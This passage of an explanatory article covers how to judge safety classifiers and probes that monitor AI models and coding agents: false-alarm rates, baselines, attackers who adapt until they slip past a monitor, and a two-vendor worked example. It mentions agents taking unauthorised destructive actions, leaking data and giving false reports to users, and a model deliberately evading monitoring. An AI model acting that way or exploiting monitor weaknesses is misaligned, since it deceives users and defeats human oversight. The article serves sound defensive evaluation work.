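The choice of safe examples affects a matched comparison too. Mishra and colleagues matched the false alarms of probes and model refusals using only harmless instructions with alarming words. In that comparison, the probes with the most training data caught 47 to 57 percentage points more harmful prompts than the refusals did. But at the same threshold, one of those probes flagged 59% of harmless prompts written in the style of jailbreaks, while the models refused 4% of them.

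Alfano and colleagues' results show how comparing detection rates can mislead when false positive rates differ. On isolated cybersecurity requests, at the stricter of two preset thresholds, their probe caught 67.6% of harmful requests and the language model GLM-5.3 Flash caught 62.2%. But the probe flagged 2.0% of benign requests and GLM only 0.27%. Over false positive rates up to 10%, all three language models tested, including GLM, had a higher partial AUROC than the probe.

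A baseline can also show that few attacks in a test would have succeeded even without the classifier. Anthropic commissioned a test of 720 prompt-injection attempts, and none succeeded against three Claude models running in auto mode. But without auto mode's safeguards, the average success rate against the company's latest models was only 0.09%. The result is reassuring about the models but provides almost no evidence of how much the classifier contributes.

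### People who adapt to the classifier

A classifier's true positive rate (TPR) on a fixed test set estimates the share of unsafe examples it would catch in similar data. An attacker can try again after each failure and keep whatever works, so their later attempts no longer resemble the test set. Even an attacker who learns nothing, and has an independent 1% chance of escaping detection on each attempt, has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. Learning from failures would raise this chance, while suspending accounts after repeated flags would lower it.

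Counting successes by goal instead of by attempt gives a better idea of what a persistent attacker could achieve. Alfano and colleagues replayed attacks recorded when their model had no probe. Adding the probe cut the share of attempts that succeeded without a flag from 8.27% to 0.56%. But 16 of the attackers' 88 harmful goals were still reached by at least one unflagged attack, down from 77. The attackers had received no feedback from the probe, so neither figure measures how well they could have adapted to it. Alfano and colleagues also leave open how the probe would perform against a model that deliberately tries to evade monitoring.

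After Anthropic strengthened auto mode against some of Apollo Research's attacks, Apollo retested it on others that Anthropic had never seen. The strengthened version caught about half of the attacks that the earlier version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught. The improvement therefore extended to new attacks of similar kinds. To learn how quickly attackers could find more attacks that get past the strengthened version, Apollo would need to search again with access to it.

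Kramár and colleagues, whose work informed the probes Google deployed with Gemini, say their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks. A developer who tests against adaptive attackers should report what the attackers knew, what feedback they received, how many attempts they made and how many of their goals they achieved.

### Reading a claim of a 40-fold difference

Suppose a company runs coding agents that produce 100,000 transcripts a day, of which about 1 in 1,000 is unsafe. Its staff can review 300 flagged transcripts a day. Two vendors each offer a classifier and say that "unsafe transcripts score 40 times higher than safe ones". Both classifiers give scores between 0 and 1, with averages of 0.8 for unsafe transcripts and 0.02 for safe ones.

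A separation ratio of 40 limits the FPR on the test data to 5% at a threshold of 0.5, which would still allow about 5,000 false alarms a day. The company needs to ask further questions, which the vendors answer as follows.

| Question | Vendor A | Vendor B |
|---|---|---|
| What is one example, and what makes it unsafe? | A whole transcript in which the agent did something the user hadn't authorised; two people labelled each one without seeing its score | A whole transcript that began with a harmful request, whatever the agent then did |
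| Where did the two classes come from? | Both from coding agents doing similar tasks | Unsafe ones from staged attacks, safe ones from ordinary chats |
| How did you choose the threshold? | In advance, on separate safe transcripts | By finding the best result on the test set |
| What are the TPR and FPR? | 340 of 400 (85%) and 12 of 10,000 (0.12%) | 47 of 50 (94%) and 4 of 200 (2%) |
| What about each kind of behaviour? | Caught 188 of 200 destructive actions, 127 of 150 data leaks and 25 of 50 false reports to the user | Caught 45 of 45 destructive actions and 2 of 5 data leaks |
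| What about hard negatives? | Flagged 15 of 1,000 transcripts of authorised security work | Not tested |
| How many flags should we expect each day? | About 85 correct and 120 false | About 94 correct and 2,000 false |
| What does a word-count classifier catch at the same FPR? | 41% | 92% |
| What happens when the agent's model changes? | We rescore stored safe and unsafe transcripts and reset the threshold | We keep the same threshold |
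| Have you tested it against people who adapt? | Yes, with feedback, and they achieved 9 of 40 goals | No |

Vendor B's classifier isn't usable on this evidence, despite its higher reported TPR, because it would produce about seven times as many flags as the staff can review. The 95% interval for its FPR runs from 0.8% to 5.0%, or about 800 to 5,000 false alarms a day. Raising the threshold might help, but the company would need an FPR of about 0.2%, and a test with 200 safe transcripts can't measure a rate that low.

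Vendor B's true error rates could also be higher than these figures. The word-count classifier does almost as well, which suggests that the staged attacks and ordinary chats differ in vocabulary. The labels show only whether the request was harmful, so the test doesn't measure whether the classifier can detect an agent that misbehaves after a harmless request.

Vendor A's classifier would produce about 205 flags a day. Even at the upper end of its FPR interval, 0.21%, the total would be about 295, just within what the staff can review. If only 1 transcript in 10,000 were unsafe, precision would fall from about 41% to 7%, but the staff would have about 130 flags a day to review. The company could use this classifier to flag destructive actions and data leaks. But the classifier missed half of the false reports, and determined attackers still achieved nearly a quarter of their goals, so the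 company would need another safeguard against both.

Vendor B could quickly get a good estimate of its classifier's FPR at each threshold by scoring 10,000 of the company's recent transcripts. Nearly all of them would be safe, so reviewers would only need to remove any unsafe ones from the flagged group. Measuring the TPR would take much longer, because only about ten of the transcripts would be unsafe.
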